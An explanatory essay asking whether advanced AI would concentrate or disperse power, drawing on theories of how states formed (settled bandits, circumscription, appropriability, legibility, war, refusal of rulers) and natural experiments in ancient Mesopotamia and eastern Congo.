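# Would advanced AI concentrate power or leave it dispersed?

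## The question and the distinctions it needs

For most of their history, humans lived in small groups without police, tax collectors or standing armies. Today states claim nearly all the land on earth. Anthropologists, archaeologists and economists still disagree about how this change happened, and their disagreement bears on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would concentrate power or leave it dispersed. Advanced AI here means computer systems able to do much of the work that now takes human thought.

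Power today is very unequal, but no one holds most of it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Large undertakings now need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Their leaders must pay, persuade or frighten all these people, and any of them may refuse. The guide warns that a leader with enough capable AI systems could do without most of them.

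No one has yet seen a society in which AI does most of the work. The longest record of power passing from many people to few is the origin of states, though in many places power stayed dispersed. Rival theories of how states formed emphasize war, trade, taxable crops or populations that could not leave. In each theory, the outcome depends on something AI may change: how hard it is to use force, how much a ruler can observe, whether people can leave, or whether large organizations outcompete small ones.

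One way to predict whether power will concentrate is to extend the historical trend, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Human beings have gone from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and Bostrom thought that this trend, if it continues, ends in a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. However, *Historical Government* (Heldring, 2025) followed political communities through Seshat, a databank on past societies, and found that at every level of political complexity a community was at least as likely to drop to a lower level or disappear as to stay put or rise. Both observations could be true, since individual states can keep collapsing while the largest state of each age outgrows the last. But if societies have no general tendency to become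 more complex, the trend alone is a poor guide to what happens when conditions change, and the causes behind it matter more.

### Two senses of concentration

"Concentrated power" has two meanings that people often confuse. Consolidation between powers means that fewer independent states or companies hold decisive economic or military strength. Concentration within a power means that the leaders of a state or company need the consent of fewer people inside it. Either can happen with or without the other. The German sociologist Max Weber drew this distinction in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), where he described politics as a struggle over the distribution of power "either among states or among groups within a state".

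| | Leaders need the consent of many | Leaders need the consent of few |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent powers | A world of many democracies | A world of many autocracies |
| One power | A democratic world republic | A world dictatorship |

Bostrom counted both a world republic and a world dictatorship as possible singletons. On a smaller scale, Europe had about fifteen kingdoms around 1200, and only seven of them still existed in 1648, mostly because royal families married and inherited from one another. The drop in number doesn't show whether the subjects of those seven had more or less say than before.

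Power can become concentrated in one state or in a few people within a state, and each can affect the other. As Bostrom pointed out, a badly run state in a world of many states may fall behind its competitors, be invaded, lose people to emigration, or face reformers at home who can see better government abroad. A single world power would face none of these pressures, so consolidating power in one state removes some of the outside checks on concentration within it. 80,000 Hours describes a path in which one country grows richer than the rest of the world combined and a small group later seizes control of that country. Remedies can also conflict. Closer government oversight makes it harder for the head of an AI company to seize power but may make it easier for an official.

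Power might also pass from humans to a large number of AI systems, which fits neither sense. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, calls this a power *shift* and distinguishes it from concentration. The notes also distinguish planned from unplanned concentration. A group of politicians might plan it, spending ten years deliberately dismantling a democracy. It could also happen unplanned if competing companies released very persuasive AI before anyone had a defence against it, each because the others would, and this left most people unable to act in their own interests.

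### What counts as a state

Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber chose force as the test because he thought the state could be defined only by its means. Political associations have at some time taken on almost every task, and no task has always belonged to them alone, so their ends don't distinguish them. He limited the monopoly to his own time, however, and noted that in the past many other bodies, beginning with the kin group, used force as a matter of course.

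Later scholars mostly kept force, territory and organization and varied the rest. Among the definitions Heldring collects, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's requires only that an organization have clear priority over others in some respects, which is weaker than a monopoly. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro's requires a central government over many communities that can draft people for war or work, collect taxes and enforce laws. Heldring objects that by modern definitions most societies in history never had a state. He proposes a looser definition, in which a state is a stable political community that provides public goods. These are goods, such as defence or the peaceful settlement of quarrels, that benefit everyone but that individuals often fail to supply on their own. The word "stable" rules out groups that keep splitting along family lines. This definition identifies states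 by their ends, which Weber thought impossible, and it considerably changes which societies count as states.

| Society | How it held together | A state by Weber's test? | By Heldring's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Egypt | Rulers had direct power over their subjects | Yes, or close to it | Yes |
| Medieval France | The king controlled a small area directly and relied on nobles elsewhere | No | Yes |
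| Iroquois League (North America) | Clans met in a great council and dealt jointly with outsiders; borders kept moving | No | Yes |
| Alur (Uganda and Congo) | Communities accepted a king as rainmaker and mediator for as long as it suited them | No | Yes |
| Kin groups that often split | Relatives stayed together until a quarrel or a move | No | No |

How people define the state affects how they explain its origin. Someone who defines it as a monopoly of force will naturally look for whatever made force worthwhile, while someone who defines it by public goods will look for a problem that people needed to solve together. Testing either idea also requires deciding which ancient sites had states. Archaeologists cannot observe a monopoly of force directly, so they look for layers of administration, unequal wealth, large public buildings or writing. Heldring notes that it is often hard to tell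 whether a public building belonged to people in charge of others or was simply a place to meet.

Because this question is about coercive power, its definition of a state should include force, but it need not require a monopoly on force. A state is a lasting organization that makes binding rules for many communities in a territory and can use force to make people obey them. By this definition the Alur had no state, since their king could not compel anyone, and medieval France is a borderline case. A stateless society settles disputes and makes joint decisions without such an organization. It still has government in the everyday sense, because even the smallest bands of hunter-gatherers have some way of deciding things that affect everyone. Some stateless peoples also had leaders. The anthropologist Pierre Clastres described communities in Brazil whose members deliberately kept their chiefs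 from having any power to command.

### Returns to scale

Whether large organizations beat small ones depends partly on returns to scale, or how output or strength grows with size. Suppose that training an AI model costs 100 units of money and serving each customer costs 1 unit. A company with 200 units can train the model and serve 100 customers, while a company with 400 units can serve 300. Returns to scale are increasing when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, and here it triples the output. Two separate companies with 200 units each would serve 200 customers between them, but if they merged, they could serve 300.

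Now suppose a king with 10 officials can keep 10 districts in order, but a king with 20 officials has to set 5 of them to watch the others, and so manages only 15 districts. Returns are decreasing in this case, and a conqueror who joined two of the smaller kingdoms would lose control of 5 of their 20 districts.

Increasing returns push powers to consolidate, but less strongly than they may seem to. The two AI companies could split the cost of training, at 50 units each, and serve the same 300 customers while remaining independent. The advantage of size also fades as companies grow. A company with 10,000 units serves 9,900 customers, and one with 20,000 serves 19,900, barely more than double. It also matters where the gains from size run out. If they run out at a twentieth of the world economy, there is room for twenty powers. The arithmetic also doesn't determine how many people inside the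 larger organization its leaders have to satisfy.

### From the past to AI

Most arguments that use the history of states to predict the effects of AI have the same structure, whether or not their authors spell it out:

1. In the past, a change in some condition moved power in one direction.
2. AI changes that condition in the same way.
3. Nothing else offsets the effect.

Perhaps rulers who could observe and record more of what their subjects produced built stronger states. AI can observe and record a great deal, so if this is true and nothing gets in the way, AI should strengthen rulers. A forecast that AI will disperse power needs the same kinds of premises, with the effect on power reversed, and is no easier to establish.

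The claim about the past may be wrong because the condition merely occurred alongside the states without causing them. This is hard to rule out because of how the cases were chosen. Heldring compared eight commonly recognized early states with communities that scholars seldom count as states. The eight differed widely from one another, and some of the other communities closely resembled them. A trait that the eight shared may therefore have been just as common among societies that nobody calls states. Communities near states were also less likely to be states themselves, which Heldring takes as a sign that some of them knew what a state was and chose not to have one. Finally, a claim about the past may hold for only one sense of concentration. For example, a weapon that lets a kingdom conquer its neighbours may also make the king more dependent on the soldiers trained to use it.

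Even a sound historical claim doesn't help if AI changes the condition only slightly or pushes it in both directions. Bostrom expected better surveillance and AI to favour a single world power, but expected cryptography, which hides messages and records from outsiders, to work against some forms of it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling. It also suggests that spending may shift from training models, which few companies can afford, to running them, which would let more companies compete at the top.

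Past rulers who watched their subjects closely still needed farmers and soldiers, so the historical evidence on surveillance comes from rulers who depended on other people. AI may weaken that dependence while also improving surveillance. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* lists several checks on power (law and elections, the spread of wealth and armed force, access to information) and argues that losing one makes the others easier to remove. If that is right, historical estimates that treat each condition separately could be too low.

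The premise that nothing offsets the effect is the hardest to defend, because it depends on everything else that might happen. Voters, courts, the press and present governments all stand to lose power and will try to keep it. Governments may redistribute the gains from automation. People who doubt that AI systems reliably pursue their owners' goals may be slow to deploy them, and a would-be dictator with the same doubt has reason to fear that the systems would act against their owner. 80,000 Hours describes these possibilities but still considers extreme concentration likely enough to be very concerning. That is a judgment about whether these forces would outweigh the ones concentrating power, and the early history of states can only partly inform it, because no early ruler faced a mass electorate or could replace the workforce.

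AI's effect on any of these conditions depends on what it can do and who has it. In December 2026 a few American laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models and keep the trained parameters, the numbers that make a model work, to themselves. Other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. Both figures exclude any models the laboratories have built but not released. The leading models can also work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.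 According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models can complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach the same length about four months later. Use of AI is much more widespread than the ability to build it. OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Since 2 December, ChatGPT Plus subscribers around the world have also had access to personal agents that, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, can take on ongoing responsibilities at home and at work.

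## Theories of why coercive states arose

Many accounts of the first states say that farmers grew more food than they needed, the surplus fed people who did other work, and this division of labour produced officials, soldiers and kings. But in China and Egypt, people had crops, animals and settled villages for at least four thousand years before states appeared, as the political scientist James Scott pointed out in *The Long Golden Age of Barbarians* (2011). Robert Carneiro's *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) raised another difficulty. Farmers in the Amazon basin grew no surplus for themselves, yet several tribes grew far more manioc (a starchy root, also called cassava) than they needed once European settlers wanted to buy it, so they had been able to produce a surplus earlier but had no reason to.

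Farming alone cannot explain why some farmers came to have rulers. Heldring sorts most of the other explanations into theories of extraction, in which a powerful few set up the state to take from everyone else, and theories of cooperation, in which the state solves problems that people cannot solve separately. Work on war, and on peoples who refused to have rulers, fits less neatly into either group.

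### The bandit who settles down

In 1920s China, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this preference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves, and people who expect this produce very little. A bandit strong enough to keep the others out can gain more by settling down and taking a regular share, which leaves his victims a reason to work. He also gains by protecting them and by paying for anything that raises their output enough for the extra tax to cover the cost.

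Suppose farmers would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and output falls in proportion to the tax rate. At a tax rate of *t*, output is 100 × (1 − *t*) and the ruler collects *t* × 100 × (1 − *t*).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Farmers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

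Tax revenue peaks at a rate of 50%, so a ruler who cares only about his own income stops there. A raider who arrives unexpectedly after a normal harvest can take the whole crop of 100, but farmers who expect him back plant nothing. The settled ruler takes 25 a year, so his total passes the raider's in the fifth year.

A ruler's best choice depends on how long he expects to last. If he expects to fall within three years, he does better by looting. Olson concluded that a settled ruler with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit again, which he thought gave subjects good reason to wish their king a long life and an heir.

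The size of a ruler's stake in the economy also affects how much he takes and how much he spends on public goods. At a 50% tax rate, he receives half of any increase in output, so he will keep spending on canals or courts as long as another unit of spending adds at least two units of output. A ruling group that also earns market income has a larger stake. Martin McGuire and Olson proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that a majority with market earnings always takes less from society than an autocrat would, and that it takes nothing for itself if its share of those earnings is large enough.

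To see why, suppose in the same illustration that the ruling group earns a third of after-tax income. At a 50% rate it gets 25 in tax and about 8 in earnings, or about 33 in all. At 25% it gets 18.75 from each, or 37.5 in all, the most it can get at any rate. If it earns half or more of after-tax income, its best rate is zero. How heavily a state taxes therefore depends partly on how many people share in ruling it and how the rulers make their living.

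The theory explains why people would prefer one bandit to many, but it is less clear about how one bandit gets rid of the others. If he wins because he already has a disciplined army and a secure base, he has something close to a state before the process the theory describes begins. Olson answered that whoever can organize the most violence rules, and that sometimes nobody can organize enough to overpower the rest. Each leader may then become the autocrat of a small territory. If their followers live too intermixed for anyone to carve out a territory, the leaders may have to share power. Olson argued that this is how England reached its settlement of 1689. After the civil wars no faction could defeat all the others, so the leaders agreed on a parliament that included them all.

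### Whether people can leave

Carneiro also thought that states arose through force. He found signs of war in the early stages of nearly every state he looked at, including the Classic Maya, whom scholars had considered peaceful until archaeologists found murals of them torturing captives. But people had also fought wars in many places where no state formed, so he compared two parts of South America to find out what else was needed.

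In the Amazon basin, villages fought often, mostly for revenge, women or prestige. Land was plentiful, and even in crowded areas villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart. The losers of a war could move to another stretch of forest and farm there about as well as before, so the winners had no practical way to make them pay tribute. War spread people out and kept villages independent.

Carneiro argued that states arose on the coast of Peru through wars over farmland. Farmers there lived in some 78 short, narrow valleys, each with mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides. As the population grew, villages split and new ones filled the remaining land. Farmers then built terraces and irrigated, but they couldn't create fields as fast as they needed them, and villages began to fight over land. The losers had nowhere to go, and those allowed to stay owed the winners tribute,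 so they had to grow more food than before. Winning villages became chiefdoms, which fought one another until a single chiefdom held each valley. The valley kingdoms then fought each other, and the Inca empire eventually emerged from these wars. Carneiro called land like this "circumscribed" and saw the same pattern along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates and the Indus, and in the Valley of Mexico. He admitted that he had inferred the sequence in Peru and could not observe it directly.

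A ruler can take less from people who can easily leave. Suppose a farmer's land yields 100 and land elsewhere yields 60. If moving uses up 10, a farmer who leaves ends up with 50, so the ruler can take at most 50 before the farmer is better off leaving. If moving uses up 50, a farmer who leaves ends up with only 10, and the ruler can take up to 90. The most the ruler can take is the yield here, minus the yield elsewhere, plus the amount used up by moving. In most of the Amazon basin, the yield elsewhere was about the same and moving was easy, so a would-be ruler could take almost nothing.

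Rulers can discourage people from leaving by punishing those who go or by making their alternatives worse. Under China's Tang dynasty, Scott notes, people who left their native place received thirty blows, and vagrants got three years of forced labour. After the American Civil War, many freed slaves lived on common land, where they hunted, foraged and grazed a few animals, and worked for wages only now and then. Fence laws in the 1880s kept their livestock off the commons, which drove the freed people back to working for landowners.

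Carneiro knew of exceptions. Chiefs ruled many villages along the Amazon river, although open forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind them. He answered that people would submit to a chief to stay on the riverbank because its fresh yearly silt, fish and turtles made it so much better than the forest. He also borrowed the idea of "social circumscription" from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who studied the Yanomamö of Venezuela. Villages in the middle of Yanomamö territory had neighbours on every side, so they found it harder to move away than villages at the edge did. The central villages were also larger, fought more and had stronger headmen.

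These additions fit the illustration, since a rich riverbank makes other land less productive by comparison and close neighbours make it harder to move. But they make the theory harder to refute. If deserts, good rivers and crowding all count as circumscription, it is hard to think of an early state that would not qualify. Later researchers have tried to solve this by measuring how much worse the surrounding soil is.

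In *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016) object that Carneiro took for granted that every community wanted to conquer its neighbours. Trapped people become subjects only if someone tries to subjugate them. Carneiro later described how simple chiefdoms could have formed without wars of conquest, but he kept circumscription in the model, which Zinkina and colleagues consider unnecessary in that account.

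### Whether a ruler can find the output

Even a ruler with no rivals, whose subjects cannot leave, has to find what they produce in order to tax it. Scott argued that early states depended on grain because it is easy to tax. Grain grows above ground and ripens all at once, so an official can estimate the harvest by looking at the field. It also keeps well and is worth carting a fair distance. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground for up to two years after it matures. A tax collector would have to dig it up root by root, and the heavy load would be worth little and soon rot. Farmers who clear new fields by fire every few years are also hard to tax, since they may grow thirty or forty crops that ripen at different times, and herders with horses can ride away. Scott could name almost no early farming state that did not live on grain. The Inca were a partial exception because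 they also relied on potatoes.

This argument is about appropriability, or how easily someone can find, measure and take what others produce. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) uses it to argue against the surplus theory. In its example, one village grows more cassava than it needs, but the roots rot soon after harvest, so nobody can carry the surplus to a distant court. A second village grows only as much grain as it needs, but it stores the whole harvest, so a collector can take part of it. Some villagers then starve or fail to raise children. With fewer people on the same land, each farmer produces more. The population settles at a level where farmers can feed themselves and the ruler takes the rest, so the surplus is a result of the tax.

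In their formal model, farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can tax or loot, and cereals, which both rulers and bandits can take. Without a state, people turn to banditry until bandits get no more than foragers. With one, a ruler commits to a tax rate, hires collectors and spends a fixed amount keeping bandits out. Farmers grow cereals only where the extra yield over tubers makes up for what they expect to lose to taxes or theft. A state can therefore survive only where cereals outyield tubers by enough, however fertile the land is overall. Where one does survive, farmers are better off under a selfish ruler than among bandits, which agrees with Olson's result.

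Perhaps states spread grain more than grain made states possible. Scott himself described early rulers extending irrigation, settling captives on grain land, and discouraging foraging and root crops. Mayshar and colleagues address this by looking at which crops the land itself favours. Rulers could not choose that, so such tests can help separate cause from effect.

Appropriability depends first on the product, but a ruler can also make people and property easier to observe, a result Scott called legibility. His Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, describes how little governments once knew about the people they ruled. Neighbours understood local names and measures but officials didn't, so officials tended either to demand too much, which provoked flight or revolt, or to miss what they could have taken. Rulers responded with land surveys, censuses, standard measures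 and permanent surnames. Family names were most common where the government was most present. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside.

That survey failed, largely because people stalled. From about 1798 until 1917, the French state taxed houses by their doors and windows, which let officials estimate a house's size quickly without going inside, and peasants built houses with fewer openings. When a government measures one thing, it gives people a reason to change it. Local notables also deliberately kept their districts hard for the state to read. Better records can strengthen a ruler, but he already needs some power to collect them, so legibility explains the growth of states better than their origins.

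A ruler's income is limited both by how much of the harvest his officials can find and by how much farmers will give up before they leave. If farmers produce 100 and leaving is so hard that he could take 90, but his officials can find only 30, he gets at most 30. Better records would raise his income. A new road out of the valley would lower it only if farmers would then leave rather than give up what his officials can find.

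### What people gain by working together

Heldring traces theories of cooperation back to the English philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, who imagined life without government and asked why anyone would accept a ruler. Hobbes thought that people without a government would threaten one another with violence, and that they should submit to an absolute ruler to keep the peace. Locke was more concerned with conflicting interests and wanted a limited government to settle disputes and protect property. Anthropologists and archaeologists have found little sign of the war of all against all that Hobbes imagined.

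The historian Karl Wittfogel proposed a more specific version in *Oriental Despotism* (1957). In dry regions, a few families could dig a small ditch, but watering a large plain took more labour than any village had. Farmers therefore had to work together and, Wittfogel argued, "subordinate themselves to a directing authority". The officials who planned and ran the works then became the state. People had more reason to accept such officials when they stood to gain more from projects too large for one community.

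Carneiro objected that states in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico apparently formed well before large-scale irrigation. In Peru, irrigation systems seem to be older than the state, according to the archaeological work Heldring reviews, but this doesn't support Wittfogel much either, since it suggests that farmers could run such systems without a state. Carneiro accepted that large irrigation works made existing states stronger. More broadly, he argued that independent communities do not give up their sovereignty unless forced to.

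Olson reasoned that in a band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace and can see whether the others are doing their part. In a society of a million, someone who works to establish order bears the whole burden of that work but receives only about a millionth of the benefit. Each person is better off leaving the work to others, and if everyone does so, it doesn't get done. Olson claimed that nobody had ever found a large society that established order by agreement among its individual members.

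This does not rule out an agreement among a few groups. Ten heads of families, each speaking for a thousand relatives, could bargain much as members of a small band do. Heldring describes research suggesting that rulers in early Mesopotamia mediated between kin groups and had no direct authority over the people in them. If so, cooperation could explain the first common institutions without a social contract among thousands of strangers. It would not explain how those institutions became coercive, because a council that only mediates cannot make an unwilling family obey, and the families that set it up might have reason to stop it from gaining that ability.

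### War between rulers

Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argued that national states grew out of kings' efforts to pay for their wars, though few kings meant to build one. He wrote mainly about western Europe, especially France after 1600, where kings already existed but had limited control. They fought to hold off or defeat their rivals, and they raised the money by taxing their subjects and borrowing from people with capital. They needed officials to collect the taxes, and they gained an interest in the prosperity of merchants, because richer merchants could lend them more.

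Tilly compared governments to protection rackets because they often charge people for defence against dangers that the governments themselves help to create. He drew on the economic historian Frederic Lane, who argued that competition in supplying violence raises costs and that violence has large economies of scale, which are a reason for one protector to replace many. In Lane's model, a prince who collects 75 in taxes and spends 50 on keeping enemies out and subjects in line keeps 25 for himself. What happens to that gain depends on who controls the government. Citizens would try to keep the charges low, while a monarch would try to maximize the gain. Military officers would also pay themselves well.

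Inside the kingdom, the king's main problem was his nobles, because he needed their troops to fight a war and they could use the same troops against him. In England the Tudor monarchs disbanded private armies and pulled down fortresses, and in France Cardinal Richelieu began to do the same in the 1620s. Even so, before the French Revolution no European ruler could afford enough officials to govern ordinary people directly. Landowners and justices of the peace governed on the ruler's behalf, and they might join a rebellion. Governments later largely replaced these intermediaries with their own officials and police. Ordinary people also had some leverage, because their resistance to rulers' demands forced rulers to offer protection and accept limits. War could reduce the number of independent powers while making each ruler depend on more people.

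Tilly warned that his essay contained few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name", and that poorer countries of the twentieth century did not greatly resemble early modern Europe. A wider difficulty is that villages in the Amazon fought constantly and did not merge. A defender can reply that Tilly was explaining how existing rulers became stronger, and that he expected different results where taxes were hard to collect or armies cost more. War builds large states when extra people and money help to win it. The same amount of fighting may leave many separate powers if a small force can hold out against a much larger one, so the effects of weapons matter as much as how often people fight.

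### Refusing to have a ruler

Most of these theories treat stateless peoples as lacking something, whether a taxable crop, a common project or a border they could not cross. Pierre Clastres thought many peoples of the Americas had no state because they understood coercive power and prevented it. In Heldring's summary, their chiefs settled quarrels, made speeches and kept the peace, while a council of elders oversaw the chiefs. A war chief could give orders during a raid but lost that power when it ended. Scott later made a similar argument about the hill peoples of Southeast Asia.

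The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how such equality could last through a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the group holds power over each individual and acts together against any member who tries to rise above the rest. This arrangement depends on how easily the others can notice a bid for power and unite against it, and on whether the would-be ruler needs their help.

It may be hard to tell from the outside whether a people refused a ruler or whether no one could have ruled them. The best evidence of choice comes from societies that used coercion and then stopped. Heldring describes groups of Plains Indians who gathered for the communal hunt and appointed police, who could whip people for hunting on their own and kill those who resisted. After the hunt, the police lost their role and the gathering broke up. These people knew how to organize coercion, but they also scattered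 into small groups for much of the year, so Carneiro could argue that the police lost their power because everyone had left.

Olson's reasoning also implies that the members of a large society should find it hard to act together against a tyrant, just as they find it hard to create order. But Heldring found no correlation between a community's size and its political complexity, which counts against a simple rule that large societies must have strong rulers. Clastres likewise thought that leaders of the large Iroquois League had no more power to command than the head of the smallest band. It remains unclear how large a society can grow before its members can no longer keep their leaders in check.

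### What AI would have to change

The theories of extraction are partly compatible, since one ruler might need to beat rivals, keep subjects from leaving and find their output. They conflict more sharply with the theories of cooperation. Theories of extraction predict that states first appear where there is most to take, while theories of cooperation predict that they first appear where people have most to gain from joint action. Carneiro's and Tilly's theories bear mainly on how many independent powers survive. Theories of appropriability, legibility and refusal bear mainly on how free a ruler is from the people below, and Olson's bears on both. The table lists what would have to be true of AI for each theory to predict that power will concentrate or stay dispersed.

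| Theory | Controlling variable | Power would consolidate or concentrate if… | Power would stay dispersed if… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled bandit (Olson) | Whether one group can overpower the rest and expects to keep control | AI gave one group a lasting advantage in force | AI kept rival groups evenly matched; they would share power if they lived mixed together and might become small autocracies if they did not |
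| Circumscription (Carneiro) | How much people lose by leaving | AI made people dependent on one state or company, or helped rulers to stop them leaving | People could move cheaply to another country or AI provider, or live well without either |
| Appropriability (Scott; Mayshar and colleagues) | How easily others can find and take what people produce | AI moved production into a few large sites that officials could tax or seize | AI let people produce valuable things in many places that were hard to find or seize |
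| Legibility (Scott) | How much a ruler can know about people and property | AI turned scattered records into accurate knowledge at low cost | AI helped people to hide or falsify information faster than officials could check it |
| Cooperation (Hobbes, Locke, Wittfogel) | How much people gain from a common authority | AI created large benefits or dangers that only a common authority could manage | Small groups could get the benefits alone, or AI helped them to keep agreements without a ruler |
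| War (Tilly) | How far people and money help to win wars | AI made military strength depend more on the size of a budget | Cheap AI weapons let small powers hold off large ones |
| Refusal (Clastres, Boehm) | How easily the many can combine against a would-be ruler | AI helped a ruler to break up opposition or do without followers | AI helped people to notice bids for power early and act together against them |

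## Natural experiments on where states form

Many early states formed in river valleys, as most of the theories predict. The Nile valley had grain that officials could measure and store, desert that made it hard to leave, and fields that neighbours had to irrigate together. A map of early states cannot show which of these mattered, because all three occur in the same places. It cannot explain timing either, since the soils and deserts were there thousands of years before the first states.

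In a natural experiment, an event outside people's control changes a condition in some places but not in others. Suppose a river moves away from 100 villages and stays beside another 100. Before the move, 5 villages in each group belong to a state. Afterwards, 30 of the villages that lost the river belong to one, as do 15 of those that kept it. The first group gained 25 and the second gained 10, so a researcher would attribute the difference of 15 to the river's move. Soil, crops and desert stayed the same, so they don't explain the difference. The researcher must assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They must also make an assumption that is often harder to defend, that losing the river mattered for the reason they give.

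### A river moves in Mesopotamia

Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, studied a natural experiment in southern Iraq, where the main river broke through its banks around 2850 BCE and took a new course. Rivers there drop so much silt that they flow above the plain between natural banks. Heavy rain in Turkey and Syria can raise the water by as much as six metres, and after a break the river may settle into a new bed within weeks. Farmers above the break keep their water, while those below it are left 30 or 40 kilometres from the river. The plain had too little rain for crops, so these farmers could move, take up herding, or dig a canal too long for one community to manage.

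The rival theories make opposite predictions about where states would form next. If states form to extract, they should appear where the river still runs and there are harvests to take, but if they form to cooperate, they should appear where the river no longer runs.

Allen and colleagues divided the plain into 5-by-5-kilometre squares and followed them through five archaeological periods, from 3900 to 2700 BCE. Their main comparison covers 932 squares. They counted a square as part of a state if it was governed from a city with a palace, a temple or a ziggurat (a large raised platform at the centre of a government area).

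Losing the river made a square 14 percentage points more likely to belong to a state. In the last period, 24% of squares belonged to one. Nearly all of the effect came from new states, such as Nippur, Adab and Umma, rather than from older ones like Uruk expanding. Squares that lost the river also became 12 points more likely to have a canal nearby. Their nearest city became 11 points more likely to have a defensive wall and 21 points more likely to have left clay tablets, most of which record goods that the government collected or handed out.

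The effect was also largest where a joint canal would have been most useful. The plain slopes gently from north-west to south-east, so one canal could serve a line of villages running north to south, while villages side by side each needed their own. Losing the river raised the chance of belonging to a state by 22 percentage points where villages lined up and made no difference where they did not. The effect was 18 points in densely settled areas and 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in sparse ones. This pattern is hard to explain if losing the river merely caused general disorder. It also suggests that states were rare because moving away was easier than building a government in most places.

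One reason for caution is that the hundreds of squares in the sample cover only one river shift and about five new states. The paper's adjustment for similarity between neighbouring squares doesn't change this. Another is that the last period begins in 2900 BCE, about fifty years before the river moved, so a state founded in 2890 BCE would be counted as a response to a shift that came later. The borders of the states are also partly guesswork, but measuring only whether the nearest city had government buildings gives a similar effect of 16 points.

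Even if the estimate is right, the canals may not have been built entirely through cooperation. A family that controls the head of a canal can cut off everyone downstream, so a powerful family might have favoured the project for its own benefit. Tablets that record payments don't show whether people paid willingly.

Among the 5,885 searchable tablets, the word *lugal*, which came to mean the head of a ruling kin group, appears only after the river moved. The lugal could act only through the other kin groups, which did the digging and repairs themselves. If a state must be able to use force, this was barely one. Historians find that from about 2000 BCE, the assemblies that had shared in decisions disappeared and slavery became more important. The river's move may explain how a common authority began, but it doesn't explain how later rulers became independent of the groups that had created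 it. Those rulers kept supplying water, and after four further river shifts, all under established states, the places that lost the river were still 10 points more likely to get a canal.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

In 2000 Sony announced that its PlayStation 2 games console would be on sale by Christmas. The console used coltan, a metal ore mined in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and buyers rushed to stock up on the ore. Its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold also rose after 2006, when investors wanted a safe place for their money, and by 2012 it had reached as much as six times its earlier level.

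*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) uses booms in the prices of coltan and gold to study what armed groups in eastern Congo do when something they might seize becomes more valuable. The booms suit this purpose because the groups had little influence over either price. The central government had lost control of large parts of the region, where militias, foreign-backed forces and army units working for their own profit competed. Sánchez de la Sierra's surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages and reconstructed the history of the villages and their 411 mines from 1995 to 2013. He compared places that had coltan or gold with places that did not as prices rose and fell.

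Coltan is bulky, so an armed group with a roadblock can inspect and tax every load. A miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner finds a few grams at most and can hide them, often by swallowing them. The table converts Sánchez de la Sierra's estimates, which use logarithms of US prices, into the effect of a doubled price.

| Chance that an armed group… | If the coltan price doubles | If the gold price doubles |
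|---|---|---|
| taxes output leaving the mine | Up 4 points | No clear change |
| charges miners a fee to enter | No clear change | Up 3 points (weak evidence) |
| holds a monopoly of force at the mine | Up 5 points | No clear change |
| holds a monopoly of force in the village | No clear change | Up 8 points |
| runs a tax administration in the village | Down 3 points | Up 5 points |

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups settled at the mines and taxed the ore, especially near airstrips, where planes could collect it. When gold became more valuable, they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the earnings. They couldn't find the gold, so they taxed people and markets, which required officials. In coltan villages, they closed tax offices and courts, apparently because they could easily tax the ore at the mine and so had less reason to govern anyone else.

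Some groups built elaborate governments. In 2017 one militia, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It held censuses, issued tax tokens and punished theft. It taxed businesses at 10%, a rate it chose to compete with the official one.

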